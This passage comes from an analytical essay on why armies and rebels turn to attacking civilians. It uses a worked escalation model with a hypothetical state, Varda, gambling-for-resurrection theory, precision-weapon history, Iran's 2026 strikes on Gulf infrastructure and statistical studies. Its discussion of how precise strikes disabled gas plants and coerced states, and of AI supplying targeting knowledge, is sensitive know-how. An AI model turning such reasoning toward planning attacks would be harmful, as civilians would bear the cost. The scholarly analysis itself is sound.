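For the stronger side, a back-of-the-envelope condition is enough to bring out the logic. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature. A government escalates if

(chance of winning with escalation − chance without it) × value of winning > cost of escalating.

The harm a belligerent risks by escalating includes sanctions, lost allies, retaliation and prosecution. Suppose victory is worth 100 to Varda's government and escalation brings a loss of 10. Before the drones arrive, the army has a 0.70 chance of winning by conventional means and a 0.75 chance if it also shells the towns that feed the rebels. Shelling is worth 0.05 × 100, or 5, which is less than the loss it brings. After the drones arrive, the chances are 0.40 without shelling and 0.55 with it. Shelling is now worth 15, so the government has a reason to do it. If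 Varda's main ally then threatens to cut off aid, raising the loss to 20, the government no longer has that reason.

It is easy to misread what happened in this example. The government's chance of winning fell from 0.70 to 0.40, but that fall alone did not create the incentive. If the chances had become 0.40 without shelling and 0.45 with it, shelling would still have been worth only 5. **What matters is how much escalation adds, not how badly the war is going.**

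An army with a 0.95 chance of winning can raise that chance by at most five percentage points through any atrocity, while an army with a 0.40 chance could raise it by up to sixty. A stronger side that loses its advantage therefore has more room to improve its chances, but whether escalation would improve them depends on what stopped its army. Gas might drive out infantry whose drones keep tanks away from their trenches. Shelling towns will do much less against rebels who get their food and drones from a foreign patron.

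The condition also leaves out the army's own losses, one of the two sources of desperation Downes describes. Suppose shelling adds only five points to Varda's chance of winning but also prevents casualties among its troops, and the government values avoiding those casualties at 8. The benefit is 13, which exceeds the cost of 10. Drones that make every assault bloody can therefore create a reason to escalate even if they don't change the odds of victory, although the government could also save those lives by calling off the assaults.

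The opportunity mechanism works through the same condition but changes a different number. If Varda expects little punishment and the penalty for shelling is only 3, it gains by shelling when the chances are 0.75 and 0.70, even though it has lost none of its advantage. So an army that starts killing civilians after drones arrive may be responding to its worse prospects, or to a patron that has stopped objecting. Statistical studies that compare winning and losing belligerents have to separate these two explanations. The spread of drones can also raise the penalty, because rebels whose drones reach the capital can retaliate there.

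### Gambling for resurrection

So far the government has weighed costs and benefits for the country as a whole. But a leader may care more about staying in power, and this can make a bet attractive even when it is bad for the country. A losing leader may take a gamble that will probably fail, because an ordinary defeat would end his or her career anyway. Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection".

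Suppose that Varda's president will stay in office only if the army ends the war holding at least half of the mining province, and that it is on course to hold 40 per cent. A risky plan would leave it with either 20 or 60 per cent, with equal probability. The plan doesn't improve the average result, but it raises the president's chance of staying in office from zero to a half. The president would even prefer a plan with equal chances of nothing and 60 per cent, though the average is then only 30. If the army were on course for 70 per cent, the president would be safe and would reject any plan that risked ending below half. Drones that cut the expected result from 70 to 40 per cent can therefore lead the president to accept risks that he or she would otherwise have rejected.

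Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, trace such gambles to the fact that citizens know less than their leader about whether a war is wise, and so judge the leader by results. The threat of removal deters leaders from reckless wars, but it also leads them to continue failing wars that a well-informed public would end.

*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) shows that leaders may gamble even when no one has private information. In its model, a leader stays in office with the support of a majority, and each person whose support counts is more likely to give it when the war goes better. The leader's chance of staying in office then follows an S-shaped curve as the outcome improves. Below the steep middle of the curve, an improvement in the outcome raises that chance more than an equally large setback lowers it, so the leader seeks risk. Above the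 steep middle, the leader avoids risk because a setback lowers the chance more than an equal improvement raises it.

The winning side can sometimes prevent the gamble by offering better terms. In the model, it does so when the outcome matters more to its leader's supporters than to the losing leader's, because it then has too much at stake to risk the gamble. If the outcome matters more to the losing leader's supporters, a settlement would take more concessions than the winner is willing to make, and the loser gambles.

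Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany's decision in January 1917 to resume unrestricted submarine warfare, in which U-boats sank merchant and passenger ships without warning. The case is useful here because the campaign did not distinguish civilians from soldiers. Germany had started such campaigns in February 1915 and March 1916 but backed down both times when neutral states, above all the United States, threatened to retaliate. By the end of 1916, its leaders expected to lose a long war. They also feared that a peace without territory or reparations would bring revolution, because they had refused political reforms that might have satisfied German workers. Britain's leaders were willing to extend the vote, so they depended less on the terms of peace. They knew Germany might resume the submarine campaign and still offered terms it was bound to refuse.

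The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble. Hindenburg and Ludendorff, who led the army, told him it was the only way to end the war quickly. On 8 January they and the navy's chief of staff agreed to go ahead, and Hindenburg said they expected war with America. The Kaiser approved the next day, and in April President Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

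The case fits the condition for escalation fairly well. The prospect of American intervention had stopped Germany twice and had not gone away, but Germany's leaders now expected much less from fighting on without the submarines. However, Goemans and Fey chose a case that suited their model, and they accept that it can't replace a test on many wars. Leaders can also gamble without involving civilians. Goemans and Fey's own examples include stripping one part of the front of soldiers to break through at another. A theory of why losing leaders take risks does not explain why they would choose an atrocity over a daring offensive, unless drones have already made such offensives hopeless.

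Rebels can also gamble for resurrection, and in Bueno de Mesquita's model they do so even though they have no voters to fear and no prospect of outright victory. They keep fighting because a group that survives may have better luck later, while one that disbands cannot come back. Suppose that peace is worth 0.6 a year to the leaders and fighting is worth 0.5 this year. If fighting will also be worth 0.5 next year, they should quit now. But if next year's value is uncertain, with equal chances of 0.1 and 0.9, they should fight on even though the average is still 0.5, because they can quit next year if their luck is bad. Fighting this year and then choosing the better of fighting and peace is worth 1.25 on average, compared with 1.2 for two years of peace.

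Rapid, alternating advances in drones and jammers would make the rebels' capacity more uncertain in this way. Groups close to defeat would then fight longer irregular campaigns, even if the new technology gave them no lasting advantage.

The incentive to gamble varies from leader to leader. *Peace at What Price?* (2015) argues that leaders whom the public can link to the decision to go to war are much more likely to face punishment at home if they fail to win. Prorok (2013) similarly argues that in civil wars, leaders held responsible for the war have reason to prolong a losing fight. A government that replaces its leader after drones stall its army may therefore be less inclined to take risks than one that keeps the leader who started the war. However, a leader can prolong a war without escalating it.

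### Reasons for doubt

These calculations assume that attacks on civilians improve the chance of winning, but the evidence suggests that for rebels they usually don't. Virginia Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) compares rebel groups in civil wars between 1989 and 2004, counting a group as terrorist if it conducted a systematic campaign of indiscriminate violence against civilians. Terrorist groups were less likely than others to win outright or to negotiate concessions. If terrorism caused these failures, the first term in the condition is negative for most rebels, and no loss of conventional strength would make terrorism a good way to win.

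It is hard to be sure that terrorism caused these groups to lose, because groups that were going to lose anyway may be the ones that turn to it. Fortna accounted for the rebels' strength, but leaders know things about their prospects that no dataset records. Fortna also found that wars involving terrorism lasted longer, so leaders who mainly want to stay in the fight, like those in Bueno de Mesquita's model, might find terrorism worthwhile even though it rarely brings victory. We can learn little from a study of rebel terrorism about whether shelling or gas would help a government.

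Leaders can also misjudge the odds, and they act on what they believe. German naval authorities assured Bethmann Hollweg that submarines could weaken Britain enough to make it negotiate before America could intervene. When he asked what would happen if they were wrong, they asked what he expected to happen without the submarines. Leaders who think this way may escalate when they won't gain from it. Leaders can just as easily hold back when escalation would help them. For example, a general who wrongly believes that the next offensive will get past the drones will see no need to shell towns.

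Finally, the models treat each side as a single decision-maker, but soldiers commit much of the violence in war without orders. A unit that burns a village after losing friends in an ambush is not calculating its government's chance of victory. Drones could make such violence more or less common. An FPV pilot can chase a civilian with nobody present to object, but the drone's camera can give commanders a record of what the pilot did. Terminal guidance makes little difference because the pilot still chooses the target.

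## What happened as precision-guided weapons spread?

If weaker belligerents attack civilians because they cannot hurt soldiers, better weapons should make such attacks rarer. The history of precision-guided weapons is one test of this. These are bombs, missiles and drones that steer themselves, or that an operator steers, to a chosen target. For about two decades after the Cold War, almost no country but the United States could use them on a large scale far from home. Iran and several armed groups and small states have since acquired their own and used them in war.

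AI plays a small part in this history, because most of these weapons follow a reflected laser beam, satellite coordinates or an operator's commands. Their record is therefore evidence about the spread of accuracy, and only indirect evidence about software that finds targets on its own.

### The American lead

American aircrews first tried laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968. The crew points a laser at the target, and the bomb steers towards the reflected light. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) puts the hit rate of these early bombs at nearly 50 per cent. The US Air Force was still slow to build its plans around them, partly because lasers need clear air and partly because fighter pilots prized their skill at dive-bombing.

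The Gulf War of 1991 changed the air force's mind. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013) reports that F-117 stealth aircraft flew 2 per cent of the sorties but struck 40 per cent of the strategic targets. American analysts later estimated that a ton of guided bombs had typically achieved as much as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. Guided weapons made up less than 8 per cent of the munitions used in the 1991 air campaign, but over 60 per cent of those used in the 2003 campaign against Iraq.

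### Which kind of precision spread

By the early 2010s, no rival had caught up with the United States in precision-guided weapons, although many American observers in the early 1990s had expected this to happen quickly. According to Watts, this was because other countries had less need to strike targets all over the world, and because hitting a moving target takes much more than an accurate bomb. Someone has to find the target, pass on its position and attack before it moves, which requires sensors, satellites and communications that keep working together under fire. Even the United States had virtually no success in destroying Iraq's mobile missile launchers in 1991, including when nearby aircrews had just seen them fire.

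Fixed targets are much easier to hit than moving ones because their coordinates don't change. Watts therefore expected short-range guided rockets, shells and missiles to spread widely within a decade, and some to reach groups such as Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed movement. One of his examples is a guidance kit, with a target price under $3,000, that screws into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell. At a range of 30 kilometres, half of all unguided shells land within 260 metres of the target. With the kit, half land within 30 metres, which is inside a large shell's lethal radius of about 50 metres.

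In *Weapons*, Mahnken (2011) likewise forecast that other countries and armed groups would acquire precision weapons, leaving American forces more vulnerable and less able to project power. Both forecasts have been largely accurate.

The substitution mechanism requires a weapon that improves attacks on soldiers more than attacks on civilians. Satellite guidance, the kind of precision that spread first, improves attacks on all stationary targets. It makes a weak state much better at hitting runways, radars and barracks, but also refineries, desalination plants and hotels. It makes the state only a little better at stopping a moving army, which FPV drones later helped with.

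### Did American superiority push weaker states towards terror?

Some American strategists worried that their country's lead might push enemies to fight in other ways if they had no hope of winning a conventional war against the United States. In July 1993 the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, described a possible opponent of this kind, a "street fighter state" that could not match American long-range strikes but would accept disproportionate punishment in pursuit of its aims. Such a state might fight in difficult terrain, or attack civilians and national infrastructure. The Pentagon's 1997 Quadrennial Defense Review warned more generally that American dominance in conventional war might encourage adversaries to use terrorism or nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

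If weaker belligerents escalate out of desperation, the spread of precision weapons should reduce the pressure on them to do so, because a state that can sink a warship or wreck an air base has less need of terror. NATO had earlier hoped for a similar effect when it sought precise conventional weapons, partly to avoid having to use nuclear ones early in a war with the Soviet bloc.

The reversal holds only if diffusion closes the gap, and a state can own thousands of guided weapons and still be unable to counter American bombers. The Office of Net Assessment's 1993 paper did not predict the reversal either. As Watts summarises the paper, its street fighter, a weak state, would combine some precision weapons with unconventional methods such as attacks on civilians. That turned out to be a fairly good description of Iran in 2026.

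American superiority also had no simple effect on Iraq, the state that felt it most in the 1990s. In 1991 Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israeli and Saudi cities, which fits the argument. But it had also fired missiles at Tehran in 1988, in a far more evenly matched war with Iran. And it did not use its chemical weapons in 1991, although it was losing badly. Desperation may have given Iraq a reason to escalate, but fear of American retaliation weighed against doing so.

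### Hezbollah, Abqaiq and the Red Sea

Iran did more than any other state to supply armed groups with guided weapons. Schwartz and colleagues write that it has given drones to groups including Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen. Well before drones became common, Hezbollah used an Iranian-supplied guided missile to hit an Israeli warship off Beirut in July 2006, killing four sailors. In the same 34-day war, Hezbollah fired roughly 4,000 rockets, nearly all unguided, into northern Israel, killing about 40 civilians.

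The guided missile let Hezbollah strike at a military target that was otherwise out of reach, but it kept firing rockets at towns. This is only weak evidence against substitution, because Hezbollah had very few guided missiles and could not have replaced thousands of rockets with them.

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil processing plant and Khurais oil field. The attack showed how much a few accurate weapons could do, briefly cutting Saudi oil output by about half without killing anyone. The Houthis, whom Saudi Arabia had been bombing since 2015, claimed responsibility. Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, as does NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US military's National Defense University.

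If Iran was responsible, it attacked without being in a losing war. It had a grievance, since American sanctions were cutting off its oil exports. It also had some reason to expect a mild response to an attack it could deny, and nobody bombed Iran in return. The opportunity mechanism explains this case better than desperation does. One could count severe economic pressure as desperation, but many states under such pressure attack nobody.

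Between November 2023 and January 2025, the Houthis used missiles and drones to attack more than 100 merchant ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, sinking two and killing at least four sailors. They described the campaign as a response to Israel's war in Gaza, but many of the ships had no obvious connection with Israel. The Houthis were not losing in Yemen, where a 2022 truce had largely stopped the fighting and left them in control of the capital.

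The Houthis also fired at warships. Iran had supplied weapons for cruise missile attacks from Yemen on American warships before 2020, according to NDU Press, and the Houthis launched many more after 2023. The warships generally shot down what was fired at them, which merchant ships cannot do. A new weapon may help an attacker most against tanks on land, but at sea it helped most against cargo ships. The same reasoning therefore predicts substitution where soldiers are poorly defended and more attacks on civilians where soldiers are well defended.

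The Houthis have since returned to the tactic. *US-Iran war escalates as Tehran vows 'eye for an eye'* (Hilotin, Vasundharadevi and Borbon, 2026) reports Houthi strikes on Saudi oil tankers in July 2026.

### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region within Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders, from 27 September to 10 November 2020. Azerbaijan was already richer and better armed, and its drones widened the gap. The war therefore tests whether a weaker side that is falling further behind turns to attacking civilians, and whether a side with a very effective weapon against soldiers leaves civilians alone.

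Azerbaijan's Turkish drones destroyed more Armenian armour than most observers expected. Human crews flew the drones and chose their targets. Azerbaijan also turned Soviet-era crop-dusting aircraft into unmanned bait. Schwartz and colleagues report that Armenian air defences gave away their positions when they switched on to deal with these aircraft, and Azerbaijan then destroyed the defences.

Armenian forces began striking Ganja, Azerbaijan's second city, on 4 October, the day Azerbaijan announced that it had taken the town of Jabrayil. Ballistic missiles hit residential areas of Ganja on 11 October, killing 10 people, and again on 17 October, killing 21. On 28 October, when Armenia was close to defeat, rockets carrying cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, killed another 21 people in the town of Barda. Armenia had owned Scud missiles since the 1990s, so a new capability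 does not explain why it fired them when it did. Judged on timing alone, the weaker side's desperation explains the strikes fairly well.

Azerbaijan's conduct makes it harder to tell why Armenian forces struck Ganja. Azerbaijani forces shelled Stepanakert, the region's main city, from the first day of the war and used cluster munitions there. The local Armenian leadership said its forces were aiming at a military airfield in Ganja and presented the strikes as a reply to the shelling. The strikes would have come at about the same time whether the motive was retaliation or desperation. To separate the two motives, we would need a war in which the losing side's towns had not been attacked.

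Amnesty International examined 18 strikes by the two sides and judged them unlawful. It counted at least 146 civilian deaths in the war. Human Rights Watch also found that both armies had attacked populated areas indiscriminately.

Azerbaijan was winning, and its drones were among the most effective anti-tank weapons of the time, yet it still fired unguided rockets into Stepanakert. The drones did not replace the rockets because an army can use both at once, against different targets. Azerbaijan might have shelled the city even more heavily without drones, and one war can't settle whether it would have. But the war does rule out the simple claim that a side with good weapons against soldiers has no use for attacks on towns.

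### What Iran hit in 2026

The 2026 Iran war is a much larger test, because Iran, the weaker state, used thousands of guided weapons against military, economic and civilian targets at the same time. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. A ceasefire on 8 April stopped most of the fighting, but the fighting resumed in the summer. *Middle East War* (Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early December the Houthis were targeting Riyadh and American–Iranian talks were deadlocked.

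Iran did a good deal of damage to military targets. The Associated Press investigation *Iran's strikes on US bases in Middle East* (2026) used satellite images to verify more than 115 drone and missile strikes that damaged 26 bases and other sites with American equipment by the end of August. Iran and its allies first targeted aircraft hangars and early-warning systems, then warehouses and troop housing. One drone attack in Kuwait killed six American soldiers on 1 March. Two regional officials told AP that the United States had moved many of its assets out of the Gulf. A weaker state with accurate weapons can evidently fight soldiers, as the substitution mechanism requires.

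But Iran and its Iraqi allies also attacked non-military sites in the six Gulf monarchies. In *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026), ACLED, which records political violence around the world, counted 172 such attacks between 28 February and 30 July. These were around 18 per cent of all Iranian attacks on land in those countries, which implies a total of about 955.

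| Target | Attacks | Approximate share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, gas, power and desalination | 83 | 9% |
| Airports and ports | 47 | 5% |
| Factories, financial and data centres, high-rises | 32 | 3% |
| Government and diplomatic buildings | 10 | 1% |
| Military and unspecified | about 780 | 82% |

The last row includes attacks whose targets ACLED could not specify, so it does not show that Iran aimed four-fifths of its attacks at soldiers. *Iranian strikes targeting United Arab Emirates and Gulf* (Nevola, 2026) reports that 42 Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates had got through by 16 March, and that only four of them had hit military installations. Al Majalla's *UAE bears the brunt of Iran attacks in the Gulf* estimates that probably more than half of the strikes in the first month hit civilian or mixed-use sites.

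Some of this disagreement comes from counting different things, since an attack may involve one drone or fifty, and many drones never reach their targets. Censorship also distorts the record, because Gulf governments have arrested people for posting videos of strikes. Damage inside a base is also harder to film than smoke over a hotel. The safest reading is that Iran attacked military sites more often than any other kind, but that attacks on everything else were far too common to be accidents.

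The economic attacks were often very precise. Reuters' *Iran's precision strikes picked apart Gulf infrastructure, blunting US war plans* (2026) found at least 135 attacks on 84 infrastructure sites. At Qatar's Ras Laffan gas plant, Iran hit two of the "cold boxes" that hold the equipment for turning gas into liquid. Some targets were only a few metres across and others were hidden under roofs, so Iran's planners must have known a good deal about the plants beyond their locations.

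Attacks on places where people live, work and stay are harder to interpret. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes a guided Shahed-238 drone striking the forecourt of a luxury hotel in Dubai on the first day of the war, and several attacks on the city's financial district in March. Iran's government said it was aiming at American personnel who had moved out of their bases. This claim had some basis, since a strike on a hotel in Bahrain injured two employees of the US Defense Department. But a general in the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, said that Iran would "hit all economic centers in the region", and a media outlet linked to the Guard listed American consultancies and investment firms as targets.

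Two cases in Amnesty International's *Deadly drone strikes on Bahrain and Saudi Arabia may constitute war crimes* (2026) show why the attacker's purpose matters in judging whether a strike is unconventional escalation. On 2 March two drones hit a civilian oil tanker under repair in Bahrain and killed a shipyard worker. Iran had reportedly tried to strike and seize the same ship in February, so Amnesty considers this a likely direct attack on civilians. Six days later a drone killed three cleaners in a Saudi labour camp about 15 kilometres from an air base that Iran attacked regularly. Amnesty thinks the base was probably the intended target. Only the tanker strike is good evidence of unconventional escalation, although the labour camp strike killed more people and may also have been a war crime.

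Iran also attacked shipping more widely. The United Nations confirmed that merchant ships in and around the Gulf were damaged 17 times in the first 17 days of March, and at least seven seafarers died, according to Khaosod English's *HRW says Iran attacks on civilian ships may be war crimes* (2026).

### Fewer deaths in the Gulf than in Israel

Iran's attacks on the Gulf states killed few civilians considering how much it fired. The Emirates alone faced 2,256 drones and 563 missiles by the April ceasefire, according to *Iran’s war against regional states* in FDD's Long War Journal. Amnesty International puts civilian deaths across all six states at about 28 by 3 June.

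Against Israel, Iran relied more on large ballistic missiles. It fired about 650 before the ceasefire, half with cluster warheads, and killed 20 civilians and foreign nationals, according to The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026). About 7,000 people were injured. Cluster warheads get past interceptors by releasing their bomblets early, which also scatters them over a wide area. A state that wanted to hit only military sites in a densely populated country would have had a strong reason not to use them.

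Armstrong (2026), in *How missile use has shaped the current war with Iran*, calculates about 4.1 deaths for every hundred missiles arriving in Israel, compared with 0.6 for every hundred attacks in Kuwait, Bahrain and the Emirates. Armstrong attributes the difference to the smaller warheads on the weapons fired at the Gulf and to Gulf air defences, which stopped most of those weapons. Accuracy may also have reduced deaths, since a drone that hits a storage tank misses the flats next door, but these figures do not isolate that effect.

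The number of dead also does not reliably show who targeted civilians. According to official figures that Amnesty cites, American and Israeli air strikes had killed at least 2,362 civilians in Iran by 7 April. The side with AI-assisted targeting and control of the air thus killed many times more civilians than Iran did. That alone does not establish a strategy of civilian victimisation, but it shows that a weaker belligerent's turn to civilian targets can be a small part of a war's total harm to civilians.

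### Was Iran desperate?

Iran had good reason to feel desperate. Fair Observer's *The Future of AI-Enabled Drone Warfare After the US–Iran Conflict* (2026) reports that in the first 24 hours, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets and Iran lost its supreme leader. According to ACLED, Iran saw the war as a struggle for survival. Iran hit hotels and airports that same day, so it did not wait for conventional methods to fail before turning to civilian sites. A defender of the desperation mechanism could reasonably reply that Iran knew it was outmatched before the war began. But that makes the timing nearly useless as a test, because a state that expects to lose from the outset will look the same as one that had always planned to attack its neighbours' economies.

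Later events are more informative. ACLED recorded 150 attacks on non-military sites in the 40 days before the April ceasefire, four in the next ten weeks and 18 in the six weeks after that. Such attacks made up about 19 per cent of Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in both the first and last of these periods, when fighting was heavy. Iran's prospects had improved by the last period, because it had survived and had damaged the American bases. If Iran were replacing attacks on the economy with successful attacks on military forces, that share should have fallen. There is no sign of a large fall, though 18 attacks are too few to rule out a moderate one.

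Iran also chose its victims with some care. The Emirates suffered 47 of the 150 attacks in the first period. They then restored flights and trade with Iran, and ACLED recorded no attacks on their non-military sites between 18 June and the end of July. Iran also spared Qatar and Oman, which were mediating. Kuwait and Bahrain, which had attacked Iran themselves in early July, suffered 17 of the 18 attacks in that period. This looks much more like coercion than lashing out. Zhukov gives a similar account of violence against civilians, in which punishment works when the victims can make themselves safer by changing sides, though here the victims changing sides were whole states. Precision helps with this kind of coercion because a promise to spare those who cooperate is credible only if the attacker can control what it hits.

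Some of the attacks were retaliation. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Iran* (2026) records that Israel bombed Iran's South Pars gas field on 18 March and that Iran struck Ras Laffan within hours. Other attacks were meant to influence negotiations. Around the time of the April ceasefire, Iran carried out its largest coordinated attack on oil infrastructure up to then, which cut Saudi output by 600,000 barrels a day. According to ACLED's *United behind ceasefire*, this was a final attempt to get the ceasefire extended to Lebanon.

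Iran's weak position gave it a motive to escalate, but the war also made escalation less risky, so desperation and opportunity are hard to separate here. A state usually hesitates to set fire to its neighbour's refinery for fear of retaliation. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, so there was less left to threaten it with. The infrastructure it targeted was also becoming more exposed. Interceptor stocks were running down, and ACLED notes reports that American forces let some projectiles through when these did not threaten American troops.

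Iran's experience is fairly strong evidence against the hope that precise weapons make attacks on non-military targets unnecessary. It better supports a narrower claim, that attackers with precise weapons damage what people depend on instead of killing them. In 1988, Iraq and Iran fired inaccurate missiles at each other's capitals and could do little with them except terrify the inhabitants. In 2026, Iran could disable a gas plant. Few people die when a plant's cold box burns, so one can argue that this is progress. That argument is weaker for a desalination plant, because the people who depend on it may have nothing else to drink.

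Iran needed little AI for any of this. Iran and the United States both used cheap one-way attack drones, but according to Fair Observer, their targeting systems differed, and the United States had AI and a clear advantage in speed. Iran's basic attack drone, the Shahed-136, steers mainly by satellite navigation, which is easier to obtain than the knowledge of which few metres of a plant to hit. Iran has oil engineers who know this, while most armed groups have no such engineers, so AI might increase the danger to infrastructure more by supplying that knowledge than by steering the drone.

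## Do armies and rebels attack civilians more when they are weak or losing?

Iran had motives of both desperation and opportunity in its Gulf campaign, so that case does not show the effect of either alone. Political scientists have tried to separate the two by comparing dozens or hundreds of belligerents to find what those that attacked civilians had in common. Nearly all of their data end by 2013, before rebels had FPV drones, and none involve AI. The data are evidence about how people behave when they are weak or losing a war, whatever the cause.

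### Being weak and losing ground

Once the Hill Front has its drones, Varda's army is strong but losing. It still has far more money, soldiers and artillery than the rebels, but its offensives fail. The Hill Front is weak but gaining. We can use a finding that weak belligerents kill more civilians to infer something about what the Hill Front did before the drones came and might now stop doing, but very little about Varda, which would still count as strong in any dataset.

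To predict what Varda will do, we need evidence about strong belligerents whose prospects have suddenly worsened, but there is little. Most studies of sudden losses are about rebels, and studies of governments mostly compare strong ones with weak ones.

### Costly wars between states

Downes's work comes closest to Varda's situation, although it covers wars between states. Downes found that wars of attrition and plans to annex territory both predicted civilian victimisation, even after controlling for other factors. But attrition is a feature of the war as a whole, and it can make even the eventual winner desperate. In Downes's main case study, Britain tried to starve Germany by blockade in the First World War, although Britain had the stronger navy throughout and won. American bombers also burned Japan's cities in 1945, when Japan was close to defeat.

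Downes can still count such cases as desperation because the term covers a government's wish to save its own soldiers as well as its fear of losing. This broad definition makes the finding more relevant to drones but the theory harder to refute, since almost any government in a long war wants to lose fewer soldiers.

Valentino, Huth and Croco reached a similar result for interstate wars between 1900 and 2003. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, they found that states killed large numbers of civilians more often in wars of attrition, in counterinsurgency, in long wars and when they had expansive aims. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions did not kill fewer civilians than those that had not.

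Democracies do not seem to be an exception. Downes's *Restraint or Propellant?* (2007), which also covers interstate wars from 1900 to 2003, reports that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants, and that they killed more when fighting wars of attrition. Valentino, Huth and Croco, by contrast, found no effect of regime type. Neither study gives reason to expect democracies to hold back when a war abroad goes badly.

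### Governments fighting rebels

Governments have killed more civilians in civil wars than rebels have. Chae cites a count of about 977,000 known deaths caused by state forces up to 2022, compared with 529,000 caused by rebels. So it matters a great deal how governments respond when rebels become harder to beat.

*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay 2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 to find out which led to mass killing, defined as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. Mass killing was much more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was more likely when the rebels had strong local support or posed a major military threat. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly, but they often depend on local people for food, shelter and information, so a government may attack those people instead.

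The last result is the best statistical support for strong-side desperation in civil wars. Drones that let the Hill Front destroy tanks would make it a major military threat, and governments facing such threats have killed more civilians. However, the study compares different wars rather than tracking one government before and after its rebels became dangerous.

The same reasoning suggests that drones could also protect civilians. If the Hill Front can hold a front line, Varda's army knows where its enemy is and has less reason to attack villages. In *Does Warfare Matter?*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2014) compared civil wars fought conventionally, by guerrilla methods, and between two sides that both lacked heavy weapons. The guerrilla wars lasted longest and brought more attacks on civilians, while the conventional wars were deadlier on the battlefield and more often ended in rebel victory.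 Drones that turn a guerrilla war into a conventional one might therefore reduce attacks on civilians, but at the price of more battlefield deaths. Chae notes, however, that scholars still disagree about whether guerrilla warfare is more likely to lead to mass violence.

Balcells and Kalyvas also found that governments usually win guerrilla wars, so the wars that were worst for civilians were mostly ones that the stronger side won. This counts against theories in which governments attack civilians because they are losing. The desperation mechanism could still hold if these governments won because they attacked civilians, or if they feared defeat at the time. A comparison of whole wars can't rule out either possibility.

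### Political cost

Two of Chae's examples show why a government's strength alone may not predict how it treats civilians. In 2008 Somalia's transitional government was losing control of the capital, Mogadishu, to Islamist rebels, and its troops shelled residential and commercial districts indiscriminately. In May 2009 Sri Lanka's army, which had more than 30 times Somalia's military budget, was about to defeat the Tamil Tigers. It shelled an area near a zone where the government had reportedly told civilians to gather, killing or wounding 430 Tamils in one night.

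Weak armies control their soldiers poorly, lack the information to tell rebels from civilians, and may take civilians' food when supplies fail. A stronger army has fewer of these problems, but Chae expects its strength to protect civilians only where killing them would damage the government politically. Voters, a free press and rival politicians can do that damage, but members of an ethnic group that the government has shut out of power have few ways to do it.

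To test this, Chae used data on 60 governments and 195 rebel groups from 1990 to 2011, with one observation for each year of fighting between a government and a group. Chae recorded whether the government killed at least 25 civilians in deliberate attacks that year, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that records deaths in war. Governments did so in 35 per cent of observations. Chae measured military capacity by combining the number of soldiers, total military spending and spending per soldier.

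Military capacity had no clear effect on its own, but a pattern appeared when Chae allowed its effect to vary with political cost. The figures below show how the chance of killing changes when military capacity rises by one standard deviation, a typical difference between observations.

| Type of government or conflict | Change in the chance of killing |
|---|---|
| Full dictatorship | +28 percentage points |
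| Halfway between dictatorship and democracy | +10 points |
| Full democracy | −9 points |
| Rebels represent an excluded ethnic group | +16 points |
| Rebels represent an ethnic group with a share of power | −6 points |

Stronger governments killed more civilians up to a point about three-quarters of the way from full dictatorship to full democracy, and fewer beyond it. The typical government in the data was well short of that point. Strength also raised the chance of killings that targeted an ethnic group, but not of other killings. This suggests that a dictatorship that becomes weaker should kill fewer civilians, the opposite of what strong-side desperation predicts.

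But Chae's measure would barely capture what drones do to Varda. When FPVs stop its tanks, the army still has the same number of soldiers and the same budget. Its spending may even rise as it buys jammers, which would make it score as stronger. The estimates also come largely from comparing different governments, and a government that has long been weak may behave differently from a strong one that has just been weakened.

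Findings about the political consequences of attacking civilians are more likely to apply to drones than findings about military strength, because they do not depend on how an army became weak. These consequences also help explain why Chae's results differ from Downes's. The democracies Chae studied were mostly fighting people who could vote or had allies who could, whereas the democracies in interstate wars were killing foreigners. A democratic Varda might avoid shelling its own voters but be much less restrained towards a neighbouring country that armed the rebels. If the people of the mining province are an excluded minority, they are in danger whether Varda is winning or losing.

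### Weak rebels and losing rebels

Weaker rebel groups do seem to kill more civilians, at least by some measures. Wood (2010), in *Rebel capability and strategic violence against civilians*, used Uppsala's records of killings and found that comparatively capable insurgents killed fewer civilians than weaker ones. Weak groups have little protection or other benefits to offer villagers in return for their support, so they rely more on threats than strong groups do.

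When governments attacked civilians indiscriminately, weak rebels sharply increased their own violence, while strong rebels reduced theirs, probably because people fleeing the army came to them for protection anyway. This matters because the drones may change both sides' behaviour at once. If they lead Varda to shell towns, they may also have made the Hill Front strong enough to gain supporters from the shelling without terrorising anyone.

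Whether stronger rebels attack civilians less depends on where their strength comes from. A group that grew by winning over villagers has good reason to treat them well. But a group that relies on smuggling or foreign aid can grow strong without villagers' support, and its extra fighters and weapons then mainly make it more able to harm them. The Hill Front's drones come from a foreign patron, so they might not lead it to treat civilians any better. This fits Zhukov's argument that a force with outside resources can withstand civilians' hostility.

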